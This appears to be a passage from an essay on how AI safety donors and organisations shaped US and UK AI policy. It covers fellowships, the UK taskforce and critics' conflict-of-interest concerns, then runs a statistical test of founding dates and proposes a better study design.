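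Some staff moved into government without a fellowship. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Matheny, CSET's first director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, before he joined RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so donors did not pay for his time in government.

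Buchanan helped design the restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which the administration introduced in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release and with little public attention. This structural change is better evidence for the power of well-placed staff than anything the Senate fellows are known to have done. But the restrictions also served the older goal of staying ahead of China, and they did not create a budget for AI safety.

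### Advisers in London

People from AI safety organisations joined Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce soon after it began. Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) lists seven initial advisory board members, of whom only Paul Christiano came from an AI safety organisation and three were national security officials. The taskforce's staff had more links to AI safety organisations, and included people with experience at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Two of the taskforce's four main partners, ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, were AI safety organisations.

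These people could influence what the taskforce studied, but most of them arrived too late to influence whether it existed. When Ian Hogarth became its chair, he found only one researcher in the department with experience of the most advanced AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had joined in April, and Hogarth credits him with influencing much of what the government then did. So one well-placed person may have affected the summit or the later institute.

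Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted that the movement had become better at persuasion. He said in 2023 that groups concerned with existential risk had been petitioning the British government for years, but that the world had changed around them. His account is plausible, because the government's AI policy paper of March 2023 barely mentioned existential risk, although the Cambridge and Oxford institutes that studied it were more than ten years old. If Belfield is right, the movement's own efforts explain the content of the political response better than its timing.

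### Undue influence or ordinary advocacy?

Critics object to the donors' methods and their priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended one of the Senate forums, feared a focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing would protect leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

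Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made a similar complaint to federal agencies.

British critics raised similar concerns. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) warned of conflicts of interest and undue private influence. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* complained that groups concerned with catastrophic risk already had plenty of money and attention, and that the summit added to their advantage.

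Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated it or its grantees. Its spokesperson argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the largest companies most. Some AI researchers disputed this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023, so the company was not united behind a policy said to benefit it. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his investment, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

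Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it added that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't require any particular worldview.

Placing experts in government is an ordinary practice, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has done it with scientists for about 50 years. In 2023 the AAAS added six AI fellows. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid about 35 per cent of the cost. Horizon gave the new programme $150,000. Two of the six fellows joined the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, which already had Horizon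 fellows.

An ordinary method can still give a donor too much influence, especially if legislators don't know who is paying. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would answer much of the criticism without depriving Congress of expertise. Both critics and supporters attributed the fellowships partly to Congress's shortage of technical staff, which dates back at least to 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. That shortage would have attracted outside money even if nobody had worried about extinction.

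*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. That is about 23 times Open Philanthropy's initial budget for the fellowship, but the ratio overstates the gap, because the $69 million also covers taxes, competition law and the companies' other concerns, and the fellowship was a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave RAND alone $15.5 million in April and May 2023, including $10 million for biosecurity.

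European figures on access are closer to a like-for-like comparison. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites a count of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023. Industry took part in 84 of them, civil society in 12 and academics in one. However, the heads of some AI companies had signed the extinction statement and asked for regulation, so these groups can't be treated as two opposing sides.

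### A test using founding dates

If politics drove the growth, policy and advocacy groups should have multiplied more than technical groups after 2022, because they depend more on officials who will listen. The founding dates McAleese lists allow a rough test.

The first step is to remove government bodies, the repeated entry for Apart Research, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's move into advocacy. That leaves 23 technical foundings in 2021–22 and 23 in 2023–24. The non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has 6 and 14. The calculation then goes as follows:

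1. Technical foundings changed by a factor of 23 ÷ 23 = 1.
2. Non-technical foundings changed by a factor of 14 ÷ 6 = 2.33.
3. The ratio of the two changes is 2.33 ÷ 1 = 2.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that both types had grown equally.
4. For counts like these, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is roughly √(1/6 + 1/14 + 1/23 + 1/23) = 0.57.
5. The logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.57 gives a range from −0.27 to 1.96.
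6. Raising *e* to those two powers gives an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 7.1.

The best estimate is that non-technical foundings grew 2.3 times as much as technical ones. But the interval includes 1, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives a similar result. If both types had really grown equally, chance would produce a difference at least this unusual about 18 per cent of the time.

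A recount shows how much the totals depend on a few entries. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, both founded in 2022, are on both lists, so the first count includes each twice. Each could go on either list. The table shows the totals with both on the same list, and then with two other changes to the first count.

| Count | Technical, 2021–22 and 2023–24 | Non-technical, 2021–22 and 2023–24 | Ratio | 95% interval |
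|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 23 and 23 | 6 and 14 | 2.3 | 0.8 to 7.1 |
| Shared organisations count as non-technical | 21 and 23 | 6 and 14 | 2.1 | 0.7 to 6.6 |
| Shared organisations count as technical | 23 and 23 | 4 and 14 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 12.2 |
| First count without professors' and university groups | 15 and 22 | 6 and 14 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| First count with METR moved to 2022 | 24 and 22 | 6 and 14 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 7.8 |

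The ratio is above 1 in every row, which weakly supports the political explanation. In the third row the interval just excludes 1, and so the result could be called statistically significant, but it depends on how two organisations are classified, so it is weak evidence. If the proportions in the first count stayed the same, each of its four numbers would have to be about 75 per cent larger for the interval to exclude 1.

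The larger problem is the assumption that technical and non-technical organisations would have grown equally if politics had stayed the same, and including more organisations in the comparison would not fix it. Before the politics changed, technical foundings rose from an average of 2 a year in 2016–19 to 11.5 a year in 2021–22, while non-technical foundings barely changed, from 2.8 to 3. Policy groups may have followed technical groups about two years later, in response to the same money or the same AI progress.

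ChatGPT could also have produced the whole difference by creating an audience for policy work, and donors were giving more to governance by then. Even if politics clearly had an effect, yearly counts couldn't show which kind mattered, because governments set up their institutes within months of the letters and summit of 2023.

### A better study

A better study would record the month when founders first committed to starting an organisation, not when they registered or announced it. Apollo's announcement, for example, doesn't show whether its founders decided before or after the pause letter.

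Monthly dates alone would not provide enough cases, because the combined count for 2023 and 2024 is only 37 organisations, or about three every two months. The study should also count attempts, such as applications for start-up grants and places in incubators, because many more people try to start organisations than succeed. It would need a monthly measure of politics too. A partial one exists. The head of CeSIA has counted the current members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40 by 2026.

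A study could compare several countries. People in Britain, the United States, Germany and India could all read the pause letter, but their governments created different agencies and budgets at different times. If attention alone matters, the number of new organisations should have risen in all four countries. The study would have to record where founders lived before they started, because a German researcher who moved to London for a grant could otherwise be mistaken for evidence that British policy led more people to start organisations.

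Researchers would also need the exact dates of grant decisions. Open Philanthropy has published pages on individual grants, some as small as about $22,000, but a page can appear weeks after the decision. Donors' private records would show the dates and which applicants were rejected. Researchers could then compare applicants who barely met a donor's standard with those who narrowly missed it, to see how often people start an organisation without that donor's money.

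Interviews could fill in what the records leave out, provided that researchers first ask founders what happened and only then mention any letter or agency. Emails and job contracts would help check the answers. Researchers should also interview people who thought about starting a group and decided not to, since a study of founders alone can't show what stopped them.

The causes are easiest to separate in periods when signals and structural changes moved in opposite directions. The British institute's change of name in February 2025 looked like a loss of interest, but the government kept funding it generously. Over the following months, fewer policy groups should have started in Britain than in similar countries if signals matter more, and more if money and staff do. The White House accord of September 2026 is a weaker test, because it was a prominent signal but the American institute's funding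 stayed the same.

Researchers should write down in advance what each explanation predicts. These results would be the most useful:

| Explanation | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Founders commit themselves soon after a prominent event, even where governments did nothing | Most had already decided before the event |
| Structural changes | Attempts rise where a new agency, law or grant takes effect, but not elsewhere | Attempts rise equally without such changes |
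| Private money | Applicants who narrowly win grants start far more organisations than those who narrowly miss | Both groups start about as many |
| AI progress | Attempts rise when researchers get access to better models, before politicians react | Nothing changes after a major model appears in a politically quiet period |
| Incidents | People with no earlier plans act after an incident and give it as a reason | Only existing organisations grow |
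| Trained people | The last people admitted to a training programme start more organisations than the first ones left out | No difference |
| Reverse causation | Governments act sooner where AI safety organisations already had proposals and contacts | Governments act just as soon where there were none |

Reverse causation would remain the hardest to test, because governments copy each other. Japan, for example, set up its institute without a large AI safety movement at home, but it was following Britain, where people from AI safety organisations were already advising the taskforce, so the movement may have influenced Japan indirectly. The study would have to trace which officials spoke to whom before each decision, and many of those conversations left no public record.
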